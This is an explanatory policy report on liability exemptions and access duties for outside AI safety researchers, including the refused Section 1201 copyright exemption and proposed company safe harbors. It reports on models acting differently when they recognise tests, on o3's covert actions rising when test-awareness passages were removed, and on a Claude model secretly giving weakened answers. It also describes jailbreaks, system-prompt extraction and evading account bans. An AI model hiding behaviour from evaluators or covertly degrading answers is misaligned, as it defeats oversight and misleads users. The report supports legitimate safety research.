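# Liability Exemptions and Access Duties for Independent AI Safety Research

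## What outside researchers need, and the two ways law can help

Independent AI safety research is the study of AI models and their risks by people whom the developer does not employ, choose or pay. For a long time it raised few legal questions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that academics mostly worked on models whose parameters, data and methods were public. That changed when leading companies began to keep the details of their best models private. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, look inside it and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can download and study these open-weight models. Developers of the most capable models keep the weights on servers they control, and everyone else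 sends text in and gets text back.

The law can help outsiders study these models in two ways. A liability exemption makes research lawful, or gives the researcher a defence if the developer sues, but doesn't oblige anyone to help. An access duty requires the developer to let specified people examine the model or information about it. Voluntary commitments have so far been a weak substitute for either. In July 2023, many AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws in their systems. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, called the follow-through uneven and found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection for such work.

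### A team that suspects a model of recognising tests

Suppose a university team suspects that a model behaves better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The suspicion is reasonable. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

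Anyone who can pay for access to a model can start on the question. For the LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, then repeated the runs with one extra line telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). The post took a couple of days' work and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is a small version of the university team's experiment.

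It also shows why the team needs to make many queries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 34% to 7%, at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about 30 runs with the extra line and 30 without. To detect a fall from 57% to 53%, it needs about 2,400 of each. Every run is a whole task that costs money and counts against the account's rate limit.

An experiment of this kind does not show how the model behaves when nobody is testing it, since Fable 5.2 may have recognised the trap without the extra line. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Working at OpenAI, they compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what the team suspects. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated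 made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The team would therefore have to vary what the model thinks the test is about, as well as whether it thinks it is being tested. It would also want records of real use, which OpenAI has and a university does not.

The table sets out the rest of what the team needs.

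| Need | Use in the experiment | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| An account | Sending any prompt at all | Anyone who pays can have one, until the developer closes it |
| High query volume | Telling a small change in behaviour from chance | Money buys it, up to the developer's rate limit |
| A version without safety filters | Separating the model's behaviour from the filter's | The developer alone |
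| Full reasoning traces | Seeing whether the model mentions a test, and editing the mention out | The developer alone |
| Internal activations | Finding recognition that the model does not write down | The developer alone |
| The right to fine-tune, meaning to train the model further | Bringing out behaviour that safety training has suppressed | The developer alone, though some sell a restricted form |
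| Access before release | Finding a problem while the developer can still hold the model back | The developer alone |

Filters alone can spoil a measurement. Anthropic screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which it kept from general release. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI met refusals on nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. On one set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI recorded 93% accuracy when a weaker Claude model answered the blocked questions and 56% when blocked questions counted as failures. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps some of its test questions private, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the prompts for 30 days.

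Filters can also be hidden from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible after researchers protested. If only one of the team's two prompts triggered a hidden filter like this, the team would mistake the filter's effect for evaluation awareness.

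Researchers can run a sharper experiment if they can edit a model's reasoning trace, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes one that it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary account does not let a user make these edits.

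Even a full trace omits whatever the model doesn't write down. Anthropic's researchers looked for unwritten awareness of being tested in Mythos Preview by examining its activations, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. Apollo notes that they found it at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Outside researchers can read these figures but cannot extend the measurements. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's internal readings tied awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that the published safety report gives almost no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The university team wants to answer this question but cannot run the necessary experiment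 without Anthropic's cooperation.

On an open-weight model, researchers can alter how strongly the model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this with six such models. It uses each model's activations in natural conversation and in tests to derive a direction that corresponds to "this is a test". It then adds a multiple of that direction while the model runs, changing the activations from *a* to *a + αv*, where *v* is the direction scaled to the activations' usual size and *α* sets the strength of the change. A positive *α* strengthens the recognition and a negative one weakens it, so researchers can observe the effect on the model's behaviour.

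Such experiments can also show that a behavior has more than one plausible explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tried the technique on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Pushing the model along directions linked to sycophancy, a tendency to please, raised evaluation awareness about as much as pushing it along directions linked to scheming. A model that recognizes tests may therefore be eager to please, with no plan to deceive anyone. Results on a much smaller open model cannot settle whether the same holds for Mythos 5.2.

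### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues took their terms for levels of access from software testing. Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs to a system and see its outputs. The researcher can then run standard test sets, manual attacks and automated trial-and-error attacks. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model uses to pick each next word, which can guide the search for harmful outputs. White-box access covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how small changes to the input or the weights would shift the output) and the freedom to fine-tune. It lets a researcher search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, trace the mechanism behind a behaviour and train the model to bring out dormant abilities.

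The same paper introduced two more terms. Outside-the-box access means access to training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. De facto white-box access, a form of what others call structured access, lets a researcher run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. When the paper was written, in January 2024, outside audits of private models had, to public knowledge, involved only black-box access and limited documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described outside access as often black-box and dependent on the developer's discretion.

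More recent work tries to define levels of access that a contract or regulation can refer to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, AL2 grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 white-box access with comprehensive information. The paper treats time as a separate dimension, which makes sense because testers with three weeks or less can usually run only the tests they already have. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

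The access labels need careful definition. Charnock and colleagues classify full reasoning traces, unfiltered versions of the model and access before release as black-box access because none of them involves looking inside the model, though the public gets none of them. They classify fine-tuning on the researcher's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. A statute that promised "black-box access" without defining it might entitle the university team to an unfiltered model before launch or only to an ordinary subscription.

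Researchers also disagree about how much access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit. The merits it lists are that black-box access works the same way on every kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and gives results that are sure to match how the system would behave in practice. Evaluation awareness undermines the last merit, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in practice. Apollo, by contrast, recommends that testers assume awareness is always present and have access to activations by default wherever they can reasonably suspect it. Apollo tests models for the large developers and so has an interest in the answer, but the experiment on o3 supports at least the claim that outputs alone can make a model look better than it is.

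Deeper access would not guarantee the team a clear result. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report for the UK AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that white-box methods are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for the decline of other kinds of oversight. Simple probes of activations are coming into everyday use, but more advanced techniques remain experimental.

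### What stands in the way

Seven things can keep the team from its experiment, and only some of them are law.

Copyright lets the owner of a protected work sue people who copy or adapt it without permission. It covers the software around a model, but whether it covers the weights is unsettled. A team that only sends prompts copies very little, while one that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it relies on the licence for permission.

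The anti-circumvention rule in Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows civil suits against people who bypass technical measures controlling access to copyrighted works. AI researchers feared that it might apply to their efforts to defeat safety filters and asked for an exemption, which the Librarian of Congress refused in 2024.

Computer-misuse laws punish access without permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also covers access beyond what was authorized. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that a developer could sue under the Act over unintended uses of its model, though they grant that the legal analysis is complicated for attacks made through prompts. They point to OpenAI's defence against a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which the company alleged that the newspaper's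 probing of its model amounted to hacking.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Closely guarded model weights fit this definition well. American federal law gives the holder a claim against anyone who acquires the secret by improper means or discloses it in breach of a duty, but it does not treat reverse engineering as improper. Trade secret law poses little risk to a team that works only from public outputs, but more to one that has seen activations under a confidentiality agreement, especially when it publishes.

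Terms of service are the contract a user accepts to use the product, and violating the developer's usage policy normally breaches those terms too. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2024 the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of what safety researchers do, including bypassing a model's guardrails. The developer can respond to a breach by suing the user or closing the account.

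A company can also block research by closing the researcher's account, which is quicker than suing, and a promise not to sue does not prevent it. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation.

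The last barrier is secrecy. The developer keeps the weights, the activations and the unfiltered version of the model on its own machines, and the team has no copy.

A legislature can block claims under copyright, anti-circumvention, computer-misuse, trade secret and contract law by declaring that they do not apply to good-faith research. For some of these laws, only the state can offer full protection, because many violations of the computer-misuse statute and some violations of Section 1201 are also crimes, and a company cannot waive a prosecution. Exemptions do not remove a developer's control over accounts or its secrecy, which come from running the servers. To change those, a legislature has to order the developer to act.

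### Privilege and claim-right

Lawyers have had words for this difference since 1913, when the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated several relations that courts had lumped together as "rights". In his scheme, which *Hohfeld on Rights* reproduces, every legal position of one person has a counterpart in another. A right in the strict sense, now often called a claim-right, pairs with a duty. A privilege pairs with what Hohfeld called a no-right, the absence of any claim. Applied to the team and the developer, the two come out as follows:

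- The team has a privilege to study the model if it owes the developer no duty to refrain from studying it.
- The team has a claim-right to access if the developer owes the team a duty to provide it.

A privilege is thus a statement about the team's duties and a claim-right a statement about the developer's. Neither follows from the other.

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, illustrates the point with an example in which the owners of a salad tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to keep out of his way. He wrongs nobody by eating it, and an owner who holds the dish so tightly that he cannot eat it does not wrong him.

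A complete defence to every claim under copyright, anti-circumvention, computer-misuse, trade secret and contract law would let the university team jailbreak the model, automate queries and publish the results without fear of a lawsuit. That would be a real gain for the black-box half of its work. But the developer could still close the team's account, and the team would be no nearer to the activations. Taken literally, the defence would excuse even a break-in at the developer's data centre, but the developer could still secure the building. Nobody seriously proposes an exemption that broad. The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues drafted protects only researchers who keep to the systems in scope and do not intentionally access other people's data.

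For an open-weight model, the same defence would meet nearly all of the team's needs, since the team already has a copy. The value of an exemption therefore depends heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights, a decision the exemption leaves to the developer.

An access duty, by contrast, lets the team see the material but may not protect it from being sued. A developer might obey an order to show the team its model's activations, insist on a confidentiality agreement, and then sue over the team's article. The team needs both a claim-right to see the material and a privilege to publish what it finds in order to finish its work. It would also be safer with what Hohfeld called an immunity, which would remove the developer's power to end the team's access midway.

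### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

Rulings, company policies, statutes and bills all distribute these claims, privileges and immunities differently. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. Who may study the model? A rule for security researchers, or for organisations that a regulator has approved, may leave out academics who want to study a model's behaviour.
2. What can they reach? The answer may be outputs, activations, documents or records of real use, and a week with any of them is worth less than two months.
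3. Who decides? It may be the developer, a regulator or a university acting as intermediary. Under a pure exemption nobody decides in advance, and the researcher acts first and justifies the conduct in court if the developer sues.
4. On what grounds can the decision-maker refuse access or withdraw it? Security and trade secrets are the likeliest grounds. Many terms of service require no ground at all.
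5. What can a refused researcher do? Of the seven developers that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, they found evidence of an appeals process against enforcement at only three: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.
6. What protects the researcher afterwards? The team may have its data and still face a lawsuit, a prosecution, the loss of the account it needs for its next project, or a developer with a veto over publication.

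## The refused copyright exemption for AI research

Between 2023 and 2024, researchers asked the US government to exempt the study of AI models from liability under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the anti-circumvention rule. The official who judged the request agreed that the research was valuable and that copyright law probably permitted it, but she advised against the exemption because she thought it would not help. Most of her reasons, given in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), concern researchers who study a model on another company's servers.

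### Section 1201 and its exemptions

Congress passed the Act in 1998, when it feared that cheap, near-perfect digital copies would make piracy far easier. Copyright owners were putting technical locks on their works, and section 1201 made it unlawful to break them. How far the ban reaches depends on two definitions. A measure "effectively controls access" to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires a person to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password is the standard example. Circumventing a measure means descrambling, decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing it without that authority.

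A ban on breaking digital locks also obstructs lawful uses. A critic who wants a clip from an encrypted disc has to break the encryption, even when fair use allows the copying. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Congress therefore wrote some permanent exceptions into the statute, including for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing, and created a procedure for adding temporary ones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress may exempt particular classes of works on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The Register heads the Copyright Office and must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

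A temporary exemption covers only the act of circumvention. It is not a defence to copyright infringement, and the Librarian cannot release anyone from a contract or another statute. The exemption also leaves in place the separate ban on supplying circumvention tools. A researcher with an exemption may bypass an access control using a program she wrote herself, but she may be liable if she gives the program to others. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) warned that most people can use an exemption only with somebody else's help, so this limit can make an exemption useless in practice.

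To win an exemption, a petitioner has to show that four things are more likely than not:

- Copyright protects at least some of the works in the proposed class.
- The intended use does not infringe copyright.
- Section 1201 is what prevents the use.
- The prohibition is causing real harm to lawful users, or will do so within three years.

The third requirement is causation. The Register may count only harm caused by the prohibition, not harm from market trends, other technology or any other source. She must ask whether the petitioner could lawfully access the work if section 1201 did not apply. If something else would still stop the petitioner, the petition fails, even if its purpose is worthy.

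Another petition in the same round shows what a request needs to succeed. Two organisations asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment, and the Register recommended one for food-preparation machines in shops and restaurants. A restaurant that owns a soft-serve ice cream machine has it in the kitchen and is allowed to repair it. If a software lock blocks the repair and section 1201 forbids breaking the lock, lifting that prohibition lets the repair go ahead.

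### The exemption for security research

Security researchers already had a temporary exemption, which allows them to break access controls on computer programs to test them in good faith. The researcher must work on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer, system or network whose owner or operator has authorised the work. Someone who buys a router and takes its software apart at home can meet this condition, but someone who attacks a company's servers without permission cannot.

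AI researchers worried that this exemption did not cover their subject. The Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group for security research, gave the examples of manipulating a model into racial discrimination or into producing synthetic child abuse material. A court might not regard these serious failures as security flaws. The lawful access condition eventually caused more trouble, because the Council copied it into its own proposal.

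### The petition and its opponents

In 2023 one person, Jonathan Weiss, petitioned for permission to circumvent access controls on copyrighted generative AI models, solely to research their biases. His petition covered sharing results and methods and asked for measures against misuse, but it proposed no regulatory text. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Starts Rulemaking on New AI, Repair Exemptions* (2023) reported that the Copyright Office put the petition out for comment in October 2023 as one of seven proposals. Weiss did not take part in the hearings the following spring.

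Larger groups took over the proposal and widened it, with Weiss's endorsement. The Hacking Policy Council, the policy group OpenPolicy and HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, argued that it should cover not just bias but other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery, infringing copies and impersonation. The Council and OpenPolicy also wanted to go beyond generative models. Their text would have exempted computer programs on any device "on which an AI system operates", for good-faith research on AI alignment. A group of academics, several of whom had co-written the 2024 safe harbor paper, backed the text but preferred the word "trustworthiness" to "alignment" because they considered it broader and more familiar. The Council adopted the change.

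These supporters said that AI companies use accounts, rate limits and safeguards against harmful output as technical barriers between researchers and models. Researchers often have to get past these barriers to test a model properly. If doing so counts as circumvention, they risk a claim under section 1201, and the supporters said this risk was discouraging researchers.

The exemption was opposed by ACT | The App Association, a trade group for app developers, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. No AI developer was among the opponents. They objected that the text was too broad, and one speaker for the copyright owners said it covered "any computer under the sun". Manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so the licensing bodies feared that an exemption for AI systems would also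 allow people to break the encryption on films. The opponents also thought it was too early to act because legislators and agencies were still working out rules for AI.

The opponents' most damaging objection was that the petitioners had not identified which technical measures protected the models or explained how research broke them. The licensing bodies pointed out that the petitioners complained about password-protected accounts but did not propose to break any passwords. On this view, the researchers were held back by the contract they had accepted when they signed up, and the Librarian has no power over contracts.

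The petition had support in government. In April 2024 the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. Senator Mark Warner made a similar case in a letter in May. In September NTIA supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research, but doubted that several of the barriers the petitioners listed fell under section 1201 at all. NTIA asked the Register to say so explicitly if she refused the exemption for that reason, because legal uncertainty itself burdened research.

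### How the Register decided

Shira Perlmutter, the Register, first narrowed the proposal to match the evidence. The petitioners had discussed chatbots and image generators that companies offer online. They had cited no research on AI built into devices, and no case in which section 1201 had hindered work on a model that researchers ran themselves. She therefore considered only programs that are part of generative AI systems and that users access as an online service.

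The petitioners' text did not fit even this class. Like the security exemption, it required a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator. But the operators were the ones preventing the research, so the condition would have excluded the researchers who needed the exemption. Perlmutter and NTIA dropped the condition so that they could assess the request.

She then resolved most of the copyright questions in the researchers' favour or found no need to decide them. Copyright probably protects some of the programs around a model. Whether it protects the model itself is unsettled, and a person who types into a chatbot may never gain access to the model in the legal sense, because other software passes messages between them. She doubted that the research would infringe copyright, but if it did, all four factors that courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the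 researchers. The researchers look for flaws and do not offer a rival product, the material is mostly functional code, they copy little of it, and their findings do not replace the original in the market.

This was not enough for the petition to succeed, because fair use is a defense to a claim of infringement and the petitioners still had to show that section 1201 hindered their research. Perlmutter considered each of the three barriers they cited.

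#### Account checks

A login system is an access control, and a researcher who broke in through a back door could violate section 1201. The petitioners described milder conduct, in which a researcher opens an account while intending to break the terms of service, or returns after a ban by using a different credit card and phone number or borrowing a colleague's account. In each case the system receives valid credentials and lets the user in as designed. Most federal district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. A New York court reasoned in 2004 that a person who enters a genuine password has not bypassed the password check. Perlmutter agreed that the conduct falls outside section 1201, but added that she was not approving it.

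#### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. It does not require a password or anything else before letting the user in, so in her view it does not control access to a work.

She also doubted that researchers circumvent these limits. One method the petitioners named was automated backoff, in which a program waits after each error message, longer each time. This keeps the user within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do it. A team that needs thousands of runs can use backoff lawfully, but it provides no extra queries, so the team still has to wait.

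Another method is to rotate IP addresses, so that requests seem to come from different places. Here she relied on a 2016 decision about a website that blocked traffic from certain internet providers. The defendants could reach the site through other providers, so the court held that the block did not effectively control access. This part of her reasoning is weaker because it rests on one district court decision and on evidence she called thin. But NTIA reached the same result, reasoning that a rate limit takes effect only after the user has access.

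#### Safety guardrails

To stop a model from producing harmful material, developers run separate programs that screen prompts and answers, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and train the model to refuse. Perlmutter thought that none of these methods controls access to a work, because a user can get an answer with an almost unlimited variety of prompts and does not have to supply anything special. The boundary between blocked and allowed content is also blurred. She cited tests by Daniel Kang and colleagues in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content although nobody was trying to evade them.

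She also did not regard a jailbreak prompt as circumvention. In an example from the record, a chatbot refuses a question about malware but answers when the user hides the question in a role-play. The prompt defeats the purpose of the safeguard, but the system processes it like any other prompt, and every part of the safeguard keeps working. The adversarial suffix, a string of seemingly random text that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, was the closest case to ordinary circumvention. She doubted that even this bypasses or impairs the safety training any more than clever wording does.

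The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's safety training. Perlmutter replied that ordinary fine-tuning sometimes weakens it by accident, so safety training is hard to treat as an effective lock.

NTIA disagreed with Perlmutter about one kind of jailbreak. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a "system prompt", and train it not to reveal them. In NTIA's view, a researcher who tricks the model into revealing this text has circumvented a technical measure. The argument is stronger here than for most jailbreaks, because the refusal protects specific text that the user is not supposed to see. Perlmutter answered only that jailbreaking as the petitioners had described it was unlikely to fall under section 1201. Researchers who extract system prompts therefore have less reassurance than those who test for bias.

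#### Control of the servers

Her other reason would hold even if she had misread the definitions. A company that runs a closed service can suspend accounts and ban email addresses, IP addresses and credit cards. It can refuse to sell more usage, change a model in the middle of a study or stop providing technical outputs. It does not have to reveal which model is answering. The company has these powers because it controls the service, and it would keep them under an exemption.

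The petitioners themselves had supplied some of the evidence for this. The academics wrote that the risk of losing an account might by itself dissuade researchers. The safe harbor paper, which both groups cited, acknowledged that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

Their examples also failed to show that section 1201 had impeded research. Gelei Deng and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks on several chatbots, left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment because it was built mainly for Chinese and repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension. Nothing suggested that they would have kept testing it without section 1201. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was investigating its image generator, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees, but there was no evidence that it had threatened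 a claim under section 1201. Other researchers had attacked ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

The petitioners also argued that section 1201 has a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful work because they fear a claim. Perlmutter gave weight to the lack of any concrete example of a project stopped by this fear, though she did not insist on a lawsuit or a threatening letter. NTIA was more willing to believe the academics' general statements. It argued that a researcher might risk breaking a user agreement but not violating section 1201, because the penalty for breaking the agreement may be lighter. That is plausible, and abandoned projects are hard to document. But the petitioners had the burden of proof, and a researcher's account of even one abandoned project would have helped them.

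Perlmutter thought an exemption might even do harm. If good-faith researchers needed special permission to write clever prompts, anyone outside the exemption would appear to be breaking the law by doing the same. She also had strong reservations about authorising people to bypass controls on servers they had no legal right to use. Running a generative model is expensive, and heavy unauthorised use could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services.

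### What the refusal settled

The Library of Congress issued the final rule in October 2024, based on the Register of Copyrights' recommendation. The rule refused the exemption, largely on the opponents' argument that the real obstacle was the terms of service.

The refusal was arguably a partial win for the researchers. NTIA had asked for a plain statement of what section 1201 does not cover, and the U.S. Copyright Office gave one. The Office considers that researchers probably do not violate section 1201 when they open a new account after a ban, space out their queries, write jailbreak prompts or fine-tune a model through a developer's service. This reading of the statute is in some respects better than an exemption, because it has no expiry date and applies to everyone. An exemption would have needed renewal after three years and would have protected only people doing a defined kind of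 research.

It is also less certain, because the recommendation does not bind courts and Perlmutter tied her conclusions to the limited evidence before her. A judge considering a more aggressive technique, or one who shared NTIA's view of system prompts, could decide differently.

Perlmutter's conclusions also cover only one statute and do not affect contract claims. She did not decide whether a person who returns after a ban violates computer-misuse law. A researcher who steals a password or breaks encryption may still face claims under section 1201 and other laws.

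The exemption would have given the university team from the previous section a privilege against one rule. The team could have relied on it without asking permission first, but would have had no appeal if the developer closed the team's account.

As a fallback, NTIA had suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover at least some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased or infringing output might itself count as a security flaw. Perlmutter declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption, it was unclear whether the evidence would have supported an expansion, and the exemption's condition of lawful access would have excluded the researchers anyway. She suggested that Congress might wish to act and invited the petitioners to return in the next round with evidence that section 1201 was hindering them.

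### Models that researchers can download

The researchers in the record had much less trouble with models they could run themselves. The petitioners cited work on Meta's Llama 2 and on Vicuna, another open model, without identifying any obstacle to it. The safe harbor paper observed that independent red teaming, or attacking a model to find its failures, was concentrated on Meta's models. Researchers could download the weights and test them locally without losing an account. Perlmutter counted this against the petition because it suggested that the problem came from the companies' control of their servers.

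The same observation supports the argument that exemptions are enough for open-weight models. Once researchers have a copy, the developer can't suspend them, limit their queries or change the model halfway through a study. An access duty would add little beyond information the developer holds separately, such as training data and usage records. The developer's main remaining power is to sue, and a legislature can remove it by making the research lawful. Many existing section 1201 exemptions work this way, covering phones, tractors, 3D printers and other things the user already has.

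For most open-weight models, however, section 1201 is the wrong law to change, because a developer who publishes weights in usable form has not locked them. Any legal risk is more likely to come from the licence and ordinary copyright. If copyright protects weights, a team that retrains a model may be making an adapted copy, and publishing the result so that others can check the work would distribute that copy. The Librarian cannot waive either kind of claim, so Congress would have to do it or the developer would have to grant permission in the licence.

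Section 1201 would matter more where the researcher has a locked copy of the model. Suppose a manufacturer puts an encrypted model in a phone or a car, and the owner wants to examine it for bias. The owner has lawfully acquired the device, the encryption is a real access control, and nobody can end the study by closing an account. The owner's position resembles that of the restaurant with its ice cream machine. Perlmutter excluded such devices only because the petitioners had offered no evidence about them, so a petition focused on them would have a much better chance of passing the causation test.

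The existing condition would also cover a company that hosts someone else's model and agrees to have it tested. HackerOne mentioned models that run on platforms separate from their owners, but gave no evidence that those platforms generally consent to research.

An exemption for downloadable models would support some kinds of safety research better than others. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Researchers developing a method for detecting evaluation awareness can work on any capable model, so this delay matters little to them. But it is a serious obstacle to finding out whether the newest closed model behaves differently when tested, because that model cannot be downloaded.

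### The tenth proceeding

Petitions for the next round closed on 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, and on 28 October the Office published a notice that sorted the proposals into ten classes. Supporters must file their first comments and evidence by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The new exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

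In the notice, the Register also announced plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which met serious opposition and is now part of the ten classes. The exemption for good-faith security research appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, so it is likely to continue. AI trustworthiness research has no exemption to renew and could gain one only through a new class. Researchers whose work falls outside the ten classes will have to wait for the following round, three years later.

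## Company promises not to sue or ban researchers

AI companies can give researchers much of the protection that the Librarian of Congress could not, because they decide whether to bring contract claims and most other civil claims against a researcher, and which accounts to close. In March 2024, while the Copyright Office was still considering the exemption, Longpre and 22 colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts for good-faith research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

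### A legal and a technical safe harbor

A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue. Longpre and colleagues drafted one in which the company makes no claim under section 1201, treats the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waives any term of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the research was in good faith. The open letter quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) asked for a safe harbor that would "indemnify" such research. The draft does not go that far, because it does not commit the company to paying anyone's legal costs.

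A technical safe harbor is a promise not to close or restrict an account because of good-faith research. The draft calls for "all reasonable efforts" rather than a guarantee. The company would also review research proposals independently, hear appeals, reinstate researchers it has wrongly penalised, and never limit research merely because the results might hurt the company. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, several of the group argued that suspensions deter careful researchers from studying flaws that attackers still exploit.

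In return, researchers test only the systems in scope, respect other people's privacy, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They may provoke any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, as long as doing so is legal. The university team could try to get a model to deceive its user or sabotage a task, but not to produce illegal images.

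### Who judges good faith

The US Justice Department defines good-faith security research as testing for a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Longpre and colleagues extended this definition to any unwanted behaviour of an AI system.

Under their legal safe harbor, researchers don't need approval in advance. If the company sues, a court decides whether the researcher's conduct qualified for protection. The group therefore objected to the policies of Meta and Anthropic, which in 2024 reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A company with that discretion can drop its promise whenever a finding embarrasses it. Judging conduct afterwards also limits how much the safe harbor helps criminals, because someone who extracts instructions for malware and then uses them has no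 protection.

Account bans are harder to handle this way. An automated monitor that flags a request for a working exploit cannot distinguish a researcher from an attacker, and the harm may be done before anyone has finished investigating. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to identify researchers.

One option is to have an outside body approve researchers before they start. A university or non-profit would receive its own access keys, admit researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse traced to those keys. The group suggested a trial through the National AI Research Resource, a US government program that already gives researchers credits donated by companies. It cited as a precedent a study of Meta's social media data in which the University of Michigan acted as intermediary. It acknowledged that the main weakness is that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out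 its critics.

Under the alternative, the company still makes the decision but is accountable for it. Researchers register their plans, including the forbidden topics they mean to test and the dates. When the monitor flags an account, the company checks whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether the prompts match the plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. A suspended researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and should get an answer within about 30 days. Companies would accept this more easily, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping the proposal was meant to avoid. For example, Reid Southen, one of the 23 co-authors and an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly banned, would have failed the institution check when working alone.

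### What companies have promised

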